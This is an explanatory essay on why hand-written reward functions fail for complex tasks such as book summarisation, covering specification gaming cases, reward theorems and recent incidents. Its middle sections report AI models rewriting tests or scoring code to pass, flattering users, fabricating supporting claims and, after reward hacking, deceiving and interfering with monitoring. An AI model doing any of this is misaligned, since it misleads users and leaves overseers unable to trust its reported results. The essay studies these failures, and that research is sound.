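# Why hand-written reward functions fail on complex tasks such as summarising a book

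## What a reward function is and why a book summary has no obvious one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving its behaviour a numerical score and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. The reward function is the rule that calculates the score from the system's behaviour.

In the usual notation, the policy picks an action a in a situation s, and the reward function returns a number r(s, a). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a whole attempt. When a language model writes a summary, the situation is the source text plus the words written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or a piece of a word). The model usually receives a single reward, when the summary is complete.

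Suppose a policy writes four summaries of the same chapter, and the reward function scores them 2, 3, 3 and 8, for an average of 4. A typical training step raises the probability of the word choices in the summary that scored 8 and lowers the probability of those in the other three. The further a score is from the average, the larger the change. The policy then writes four more summaries. The calculation uses only the scores, so if a bad summary got the 8, training makes bad summaries more likely just as efficiently.

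For some tasks, the reward is easy to define. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter note in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that chess and Go programs are rewarded for winning. The rules of chess define checkmate, a short program can detect it, and a win is what the designer wants.

A reward function for driving is already harder to write. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, points out that nobody has a perfect definition of driving, so designers use what they can measure, such as the absence of accidents. That reward is also sparse if it comes only at the end of a trip, because the policy gets no guidance along the way. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, for instance minus the squared distance between the vehicle's position and its destination. This helps until the right route differs from the most direct one. The same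 paper warns that in a maze, a reward for closeness to the goal can produce a policy that goes around the maze when the designer wanted it to go through.

### Four things a summary needs

Summarising a novel has no obvious event for a reward function to check for, such as checkmate in chess or arrival at a destination. In 2021 the AI company OpenAI trained language models to summarise whole books and paid people, known as labelers, to write and compare summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) includes the labelers' guidelines, which list four criteria: coverage, accuracy, coherence and abstraction.

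Coverage means that everything in the summary is important and that nothing more important is missing. A programmer could approximate it by counting the named characters that appear, or the words the summary shares with one that a person wrote. But such counts reward including more, and the guidelines penalise unnecessary small details as well as omissions. The formula would need a measure of importance, which depends on the whole book. In a mystery, an early detail may matter only because of the ending. Wu and colleagues also describe books in which love or resentment builds through many small details. Together these form a prominent theme, but each is too minor for a chapter summary, and no property of the individual sentences shows that they matter.

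The accuracy criterion requires the summary to reflect the original faithfully. A reward function could score this as the share of the summary's sentences that are true of the book, but it is hard to write a formula that checks whether each sentence is true. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand, and OpenAI's model summarised this as a proposal of marriage, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. Comparing strings of words will not distinguish the two readings. A current language model given the whole chapter might well get this right, but then a trained model does the judging and the reward is no longer a hand-written formula. The share of true sentences also ignores which facts the summary includes, so a summary that said only "A woman has several sisters" would score 100 per cent.

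Labelers had to judge coherence from the summary alone, deciding whether it was confusing, ambiguous or illogical. One model-written summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* moves from the brutality of politics to "He introduces Laura", reports in the next sentence that she has breast cancer, and continues with American policy in the Middle East. Labelers rated it the best of nine summaries by that model. A program that checked grammar and pronouns would pass it, since "she" plainly refers to Laura, but a reader can't tell who Laura is or why she is mentioned.

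Finally, abstraction means describing larger arcs and themes where possible, instead of listing events. It applies mainly to summaries of longer stretches of a book. The share of words in the summary that do not appear in the source is a poor measure of abstraction, because a page of random entries from a medical dictionary would score very high.

Even with a usable formula for each criterion, the programmer would have to combine them into a single number, most simply as a weighted sum:

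R = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × accuracy + w₃ × coherence + w₄ × abstraction

A designer who combines several goals into one reward function has to choose how much weight each gets. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a control task that has a main goal and up to three constraints on behaviour. The right weights are not intuitive, and practitioners often choose them by trial and error. The search covered seven values for each constraint's weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. A full grid has 7 settings for one constraint, 49 for two and 343 for three. Expert knowledge or a cleverer search can reduce the number, but the work concludes that the approach does not scale as the control problem grows more complex.

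The formula for summaries has four weights, but only the three ratios between them matter, so the same grid would again have 343 settings. Each setting would need its own training run, and somebody would then have to read the summaries to see which one had worked.

A single set of weights is also unlikely to suit every book. A detective story and a family saga need different balances of event and theme, and OpenAI's guidelines left the importance of abstraction to the labeler's judgement. A weighted sum also lets one quality compensate for another, so a summary that names the wrong murderer can make up the points it loses for accuracy by being fluent and well proportioned. The programmer can add a rule for that error, but other errors will need more rules.

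Length affects all four criteria. If labelers prefer longer summaries because they contain more, training will produce the longest summaries the limits allow. Wu and colleagues therefore asked labelers comparing, say, a 100-token summary with a 200-token one to decide which made better use of its length. A person can do this without much trouble, but a formula would have to specify how good a summary of each length could be.

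The right formula may still exist. The reward hypothesis, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, holds that any goal can be expressed as the maximisation of a single number. Even if this is true, knowing that the function exists does little to help the person who has to write it down. The work therefore argues against treating the hypothesis as a restriction on how designers specify real problems.

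Wu and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, compared with tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour. After reading the whole book, their labelers agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. People can state the criteria on half a page and mostly agree when they apply them, but it is difficult to turn those criteria into a computation.

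### Three ways to supply the number

The most direct way to specify a reward is to write the reward function by hand, as a formula or a program. Mathewson (2024) writes in *The Reward Problem* that rewards most often come from a person programming a function that maps the system's observations and actions to a number. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, which count the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, are also hand-written rewards, because the scoring rule is a fixed count even though a person has to write the reference. Hand-written rewards take little compute to run, and anyone can inspect the code, but a programmer has to do the work again for each new setting. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment first needs its own reward function.

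A reward model moves the work from programming to judging. Labelers look at two outputs for the same input and choose the better one, and developers train a separate model to predict these choices. The usual arrangement ties the difference between two scores to the odds that a labeler would prefer one output to the other:

log(odds that A beats B) = r(A) − r(B)

A lead of 1 point corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. The developers then use r as the reward for training the policy. Nobody has to specify how much coherence matters relative to coverage, because the labelers' choices implicitly reflect that trade-off. But people must make a great many judgements, and the model can only estimate what they would have chosen in cases they never saw.

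With a rubric, the designer writes the criteria in words, and a verifier, which can be a program or another language model, applies them. Each rubric is written for a single prompt. For a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, it might give three points for reporting that Elizabeth refuses Darcy's first proposal, two for explaining why her opinion of him changes, and one for leaving out the dinner menus. The verifier checks the summary against each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned. A criterion such as "explains why her opinion changes" needs no formula, which is a large advantage over hand-written code. But the criteria and their weights are fixed in advance, so a summary earns nothing for a merit that nobody thought to list.

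These methods overlap in practice. The verifier that applies a rubric may have learned from human judgements, and a designer may add a hand-written length penalty to a reward model. The methods differ in whether people express their knowledge of the task as code, as choices between finished outputs, or as criteria in ordinary language.

### Reward engineering and its vocabulary

Daniel Dewey (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, named this kind of work "reward engineering". His principle is that as systems trained by reinforcement learning become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards becomes more important and more difficult. A chess program can only make legal moves, which leaves little room for a crude reward to do harm. A system that can produce any text has far more ways to get a high reward, and its designer has to consider all of them.

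*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, cites Dewey's paper. Paul Christiano, later one of the two managers of OpenAI's book-summary project, took up the term with a different emphasis in a note entitled *Reward engineering*. He uses it for research that replaces a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient one, defined by a machine learning system rather than specified explicitly by a person. He proposes, among other things, training a learner to predict human judgements and using the predictions when real feedback is too expensive, which amounts to a reward model. Christiano has also argued that judging an answer can take more knowledge than producing it, a difficulty for any method that relies on a judge. The term has since spread beyond AI safety, and *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning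 Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) surveys the engineering literature under that name. In the broad sense, reward engineering means designing rewards so that a system that earns a high reward also behaves as its designer intended.

That definition depends on a difference between what designers want and what they measure. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is a measurable reward used in place of the intended objective, which it only partly matches.

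*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an account of how the gap arises. A designer makes sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training situations they have in mind. Later the system meets a situation the designer did not consider, such as a new type of terrain, and the same reward leads to the wrong behaviour. The paper concludes that a written reward is only evidence about what its designer wants, and should be interpreted in light of the situations it was written for. By the same reasoning, a summary reward that someone tuned on detective novels is weak evidence of what that person would want from a summary of *Middlemarch*.

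Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that serves the intended objective badly. Over-optimisation means training so hard on a proxy reward that the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. The two often occur together. For example, the reward could be the number of characters that a summary mentions by name. An untrained policy writes vaguely about "a man" and "his friend", so the first rounds of training improve the summaries by naming the protagonists, which helps the reader follow the plot. With further training, the policy adds minor characters and starts to convey the plot less well. Eventually it produces only a list of names. That list is the reward hack, but over-optimisation began earlier, when additional names started to make the summaries worse. Even this crude reward function would have been useful if training had stopped before then.

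The case against hand-written rewards for complex tasks therefore rests on two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that a written reward leaves out part of the task. This is close to a truism on its own, and it matters only if training leads the policy to exploit the omission. The second is that supplying what is missing takes more and more human effort as tasks become more complex, whether that effort goes into code, comparisons or criteria. The second claim is more open to challenge, because it would fail if language models could write the missing reward terms themselves, or judge the results reliably, with human effort that hardly grew with the length of the book.

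## Recorded failures in games, robots and language models

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list since 2018 of systems that satisfied their stated objective without doing what was intended. She calls this specification gaming, a term that largely overlaps with reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported around 60 examples on the list in *Specification gaming*. Krakovna says there are over 70 in AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. A copy saved in April 2024 under the title *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, a few of which combine several behaviours.

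Many of the systems on the list are evolutionary algorithms, which keep the highest-scoring candidates from a population and vary them instead of adjusting a single policy. Their scoring formula serves the same purpose as a reward function. Only one of the 62 entries concerns a system that writes prose. In 2019, a change to the code that trained a language model accidentally flipped the sign of its reward, and the model learned to produce fluent, obscene text. A programmer can fix this kind of mistake quickly. The other cases are more instructive because the code mostly did what its programmer intended.

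Most of the recorded failures result from one of six faults. The designer leaves out something that matters, puts an easy measure in place of the real goal, or gives the parts of the reward the wrong weights. The reward may be right only in the conditions the designer had in mind. In other cases, the system can influence the measuring device or mislead the person or model that gives the score. The faults overlap, and other classifications exist. *New paper* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names four mechanisms by which a proxy measure breaks under optimisation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. That scheme describes how the link between proxy and goal fails, while sorting by the designer's mistake makes it easier to see what a better reward would have needed.

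### A missing condition and an easy substitute

Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which is one block's height above the table when the red block sits on the blue one. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face to the same height and was easier than picking the block up and placing it.

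Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward did not require the top face to be above the bottom face, or the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to miss until someone has seen the flipped block.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case on the list, in which an agent learned to play the motorboat racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's existing score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing.

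The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than human players' scores.

Krakovna and colleagues interpret the same case slightly differently, treating the targets as intermediate rewards, also called shaping rewards, that changed the best strategy. A similar reward changed the best strategy for a simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in circles. Under either interpretation, the score counted targets accurately but was a poor measure of racing.

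Clark and Amodei thought that very little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. That is plausible, because anyone who watches the boat for a few seconds can see that it is not racing. But a person checking whether a summary omits the most important event in a novel needs to know the novel.

### The weights in a GPT-4o update

Developers of commercial language models combine many reward signals, so they have to decide how to weight them at every update. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and pleasing to users, among other things, and that the relative weights of these signals shape how the model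 behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer wins:

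frank: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4

flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 7.2 to 6.8. The ranking flips when the primary signal's weight falls below two thirds. Both signals are as accurate as before, and a designer couldn't tell from the scores alone that the weight should stay above two thirds.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the change. Each modification had looked beneficial on its own, and the finished model generally did well in automated evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had gone into the reward, so they were likely to share its bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery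 and went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, four days after the rollout started.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, the company points to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal but calls this an early assessment, and adds that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. It does not say how heavily the signal was weighted or report a training run without it. The explanation is credible because OpenAI could inspect its own training, but outsiders cannot check how much of the change the new signal caused.

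People supplied the clicks, but someone still had to decide how much weight to give them, even though nobody at OpenAI had tried to write a formula for good conversation.

### Conditions that the designer took for granted

Several systems on the list found situations that their designers had not considered, which is the problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe. Feldt (1998) used an evolutionary algorithm to develop a program for landing aircraft in a simulator, where a gentle landing was supposed to score well. Some of the evolved programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, causing an overflow. The simulator then estimated the force as zero and awarded a perfect score. Rewarding low force in a landing is reasonable as long as the simulator records the force correctly.

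*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case of the same fault outside a simulator, although the only evidence is a social media post. The poster wanted a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to move around without bumping into things, so they connected it to a neural network and rewarded it for speed while penalising hits on its bumper sensors. Bumper hits are a good measure of collisions when the robot drives forwards, but it has no bumpers on the back, so it learned to drive backwards.

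Krakovna and colleagues discuss a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem was the designers' false assumption about the simulator's physics, not the simulator's bug. The designers probably didn't notice they had assumed anything. Someone who designs a reward for a traffic-control system might similarly assume that the road network's software has no security holes. The researchers expect designers to make more such assumptions as tasks become too complex for them to consider every detail.

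This prediction is reasonable and, if correct, would support the claim that rewards take more work to write as tasks become more complex. The list cannot be used to test it, because it does not record how complex each task was or how many details its designer had considered.

### Scorers within a system's reach

GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software. In a case Weimer described in 2013, the scoring rule compared the repaired program's output with the correct output stored in a text file. GenProg deleted the file and made the program print nothing, which satisfied the comparison.

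Krakovna and colleagues call it reward tampering when a system changes whatever defines or records its reward. A reward function is code on a computer and a preference is a state of somebody's brain, so an agent that acts in the real world can in principle affect either. A designer who writes a reward formula usually assumes that the agent won't be able to change it.

By 2025 this assumption had become unsafe for language models that write and run code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports on tests of several developers' models on tasks in software development and AI research. METR had tried the tasks on people and models beforehand to make them hard to cheat on. Instead of solving the problems, some models modified the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the answer that the scorer used to check their work. These attempts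 often succeeded.

The models appeared to understand what users wanted. When METR asked them about cheating, they disavowed it, and their answers showed that they recognised it as contrary to users' intentions. Clearer instructions did not reliably help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from MIRI, reprints METR's hacking rates for different versions of a prompt. The rate was 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt, and the same when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 70 per cent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests few attempts per prompt, so the differences may be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the lack of any large fall.

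METR was testing finished models, so its scores did not train them. The behaviour probably came from earlier training, where similar tricks had earned a reward. Rogero quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models during reinforcement learning, including the line "We can circumvent verify to always return true." He also cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that had reinforcement learning late in their development showed higher rates of reward hacking.

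Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. According to Rogero, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of its abilities.

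In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, during an evaluation. METR investigated and found that the models seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

### Judges that a system can mislead

A designer who cannot write a suitable formula can ask a person to score the result, but the person may see only part of it. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used human judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it looked to the evaluator as if it was holding the object. Some early movements happened to look like a grasp, the evaluator approved of them, and training made them more frequent, so the behaviour need not involve anything like an intention to deceive. A second camera might have shown that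 the hand was not holding the object.

Trained models can make similar mistakes when they give the score. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from an image classifier trained on pictures of success and failure. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that was missing from the classifier's examples of failure, and the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. Replacing the formula with a classifier had moved part of the work to choosing the training pictures. Rubrics checked by a language model can have the same weakness.

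OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit in ChatGPT to a single reward signal. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The mentions kept increasing in later models. They were concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The rate of goblin mentions per response was roughly 78 times higher with that personality than without it.

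OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. To find the cause, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined. Nobody had decided to reward goblins, but the reward seems to have favoured a superficial sign of playfulness as if it were playfulness itself.

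The habit also appeared in responses where the Nerdy reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured some outputs that mentioned creatures, developers reused model outputs as training examples, and the next model became more likely to mention creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of creatures.

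This is much stronger evidence about cause than the account of the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI compared outputs for the same task and could see which ones the reward favoured. The account of how the habit spread is less certain, since the matching increases suggest transfer but don't show each step of the loop.

A model that learns to exploit its rewards can also develop more worrying behaviour. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a study of this effect in November 2025. Rogero reports that the rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research rose drastically. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a tester who only chatted with the model could have missed it.

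Anthropic had more success with what it calls inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that then hacks is following its instructions, so training does not reinforce disobedience along with the hack. Researchers do not have a good explanation for why this works, and later work has found gaps in the method. The study gives designers a reason to care about exploits that look harmless, because they may cause damage in tasks that the faulty reward never scored. It does not show how often ordinary training produces the same effect.

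### Why the cases give no failure rate

Krakovna's list leaves out the reward functions that worked, and nobody knows how many there were, so it does not give a failure rate. Sixty or seventy failures over several decades could come from a method that fails half the time or very rarely. Clark and Amodei wrote that using imperfect but easily measured proxies often works well.

The examples are also skewed towards striking failures. Anyone can submit one through a form, and people are more likely to submit a boat that goes round in circles on fire than a robot that stacks blocks slightly askew. The list is meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack, so it leaves out work that is merely mediocre. This is a serious gap for summaries, because a crude reward may produce a summary that scores well but covers the plot a little worse than it should more often than it produces an obvious hack.

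*SpecBench* (2026) shows that a proxy can overstate the quality of an agent's work even when the agent isn't deliberately exploiting it. Coding agents build large programs, which are then scored on a set of validation tests and a second set that the developers hold back. One program passed 97 per cent of the validation tests and none of the held-back tests. But when the researchers inspected a range of programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features failed in combination. In a database task, for example, agents wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping records, and the program failed when a query needed several of these at once.

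Audits and purpose-built tests do count the attempts, but their rates vary widely. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of coding tasks. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Transluce, a research organisation, examined coding sessions with real users and classed the misbehaviour in nearly 2 per cent of them as severe. Rogero collects all these figures, which measure different things in different settings and so can't be meaningfully averaged.

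Even a closely controlled test does not yield a general rate of hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of known loopholes in 21 text-based games to make it possible to detect when a model used one. A model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another, even for loopholes of the same type, partly because some were easier to find than others.

Studies also disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites Cursor's report and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, which both found that they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception. *SpecBench* found less reward hacking among more capable models. Thaman's benchmark suggests that models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions, so the disagreement may come from how difficult each study's tasks were for the models it tested.

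The cause of a failure often has to be inferred as well. Krakovna told AI Impacts that with language models, it is a judgement call whether a case is specification gaming or a lack of ability. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a fact about a work of art. The agent fetched a web page and got only an introductory fragment, but it claimed that the article stated the answer directly, and it passed the test. The researchers concluded that it had skipped the check and probably made up the supporting claims. They did not count this as reward hacking, because nothing showed that the claims had targeted a weakness in the grading or had caused the pass. The verifier may have been too weak.

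Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent rewarded only for collecting the coin might still learn to run to the right, and then run past the coin when somebody moves it. An observer who saw only this last run could wrongly blame the reward function.

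Experiments can sometimes distinguish between such explanations. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers one style of code and then starts writing in that style. Researchers at OpenAI point out that the model may be pursuing the reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. With Apollo Research, they therefore trained OpenAI's o3 model to believe that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users and developers, so it could not satisfy both. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed.

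## What has been proved about rewards that leave something out

Recorded failures don't show how often reward functions fail, but a theorem applies to every reward function that meets its assumptions. A theorem can prove that one kind of omission is harmless, or that another must do damage if training goes on long enough. Writing a summary often meets the assumptions only in part, which limits what a designer can conclude from the theorem.

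### Whether one number can express any goal

The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. If it were false for summaries, no programmer could write the right reward function.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, the usual kind, which depends only on the current step. One of their definitions treats a task as a list of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total and every other policy earns less.

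In a more concrete version of one of their counterexamples, an agent moves back and forth between rooms X and Y, each with a red and a blue button. The designer wants it to press one colour in X and the other in Y, and doesn't mind which is which. If a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal, then red and blue are both best choices in X, because one optimal policy presses red there and the other presses blue. The same is true in Y. An agent that always presses red therefore earns the maximum reward too, so no Markov reward can rank both acceptable policies above all the others.

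Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that typically had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. But the designer must first supply the acceptable policies, and someone who could list every acceptable way of summarising a novel would have little need for a reward function.

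The button problem disappears if the agent's situation includes the last button it pressed. A model that writes summaries already has this kind of information, because its situation includes all the words so far. A rule such as "use British or American spelling, but not both" has the same structure as the button task, but a reward for the finished text can express it easily.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories (everything an agent observes and does) or between lotteries whose outcomes are histories. Four of the conditions a goal must meet come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Any two options must be comparable. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. If A is better than B, a coin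 toss between A and C must be better than the same toss between B and C. If B lies between A and C in value, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

If the preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks all the options correctly. The reward for a new step t after a history h can then be the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

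Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward equals the utility of the complete history, up to a constant. But this reward may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition. Adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which gives:

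u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The button task does not meet this condition, because the colour pressed in X determines which colour is better in Y, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference.

The conditions rule out some goals that a publisher might have. Suppose a publisher wants as much coverage as possible, provided that its summaries average no more than one error each. Policy A has a coverage of 6 and makes one error per summary, B has 9 and makes two, and C has 3 and makes none. The publisher prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it uses C for half of its books. C and A together average a coverage of 4.5 and half an error, while C and B average a coverage of 6 and exactly one error, so the publisher now prefers B for the other half. No single reward can produce this reversal, because C contributes the same amount in both cases.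 Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate their conditions.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question whether people can always compare two options. Some philosophers doubt that happiness and justice share a common scale, and a reader may have no settled view on whether a summary that captures a novel's mood is better than one that gets the plot right. They don't reject rewards, but ask designers to notice what they give up by using one. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) goes further, arguing against relying on a single number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and modal goals, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does.

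These results don't explain why summaries in particular are hard. If a designer can consistently rank all possible summaries of a book, including lotteries between them, then some reward function represents that ranking.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward. It defines the task, and it can also guide the agent so that the task is easier to learn. Rewards added as guidance sometimes change the task by accident. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

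Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general way to avoid this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each situation s a potential Φ(s), for instance minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus a hint:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the hint is the rise in potential. An agent that rides 10 metres towards the goal earns 10 points and loses them by riding 10 metres back, so riding in a circle earns nothing. If the agent earned points for approaching the goal but lost none for moving away, each circle would earn 10.

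The proof consists of adding up the discounted hints over an attempt of T steps. Every potential appears twice with opposite signs, except those at the beginning and the end:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no control over where it starts, so the hints shift the total of every policy by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any hint without this form changes the best policy for some environment and some underlying reward. A designer who knows the environment well may find other hints that work, but only this form is safe in general.

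A driving reward equal to minus the squared distance to the destination at every moment does not have this form. A reward equal to the discounted change in that quantity would, and it would not change which route through a maze is best.

For a summary, the potential could be the number of important plot points covered so far. The model would get credit as it covered each one, and the last step would cancel that credit. This might speed up training considerably. But the theorem shows that the best policy stays the same as under the designer's original reward, even if that reward was wrong. If the score for the finished summary ignores accuracy, adding this credit will not make an accurate summary earn any more reward.

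### What happens to the omitted qualities

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examined what happens when a proxy reward leaves out things that people care about. In their model the world has L attributes, and more of each is better. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each attribute k has a minimum value bₖ. The proxy reward rises with some of the attributes but does not depend on the others. If optimising the proxy leads to a final state s*, every omitted attribute is at its minimum:

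s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

If the proxy omits accuracy, and accuracy is still above its minimum, the policy can raise the proxy by moving a little effort from accuracy to coverage, which the proxy does measure, so optimisation has not finished. The proof depends on being able to convert effort on any omitted attribute into something the proxy measures.

Suppose the true quality of a summary is √c + √a, where c is the effort put into coverage and a is the effort put into accuracy. Because of the square roots, each further unit of effort on either one adds less quality than the one before. The proxy measures only c. The policy has 10 units of effort available and starts with 2 on coverage, 2 on accuracy and 6 unused.

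| Stage | c | a | Proxy | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Idle units go to coverage | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| Accuracy's units go there too | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| True best | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

Using the idle units doesn't reduce accuracy, so at first both the proxy and the true quality rise. After that, more coverage means less accuracy. Moving one unit from accuracy to coverage adds 0.17 for coverage and subtracts 0.41 for accuracy, while moving the last one adds 0.16 and subtracts a full point. The proxy rises throughout, so the designer can't tell from the score when to stop.

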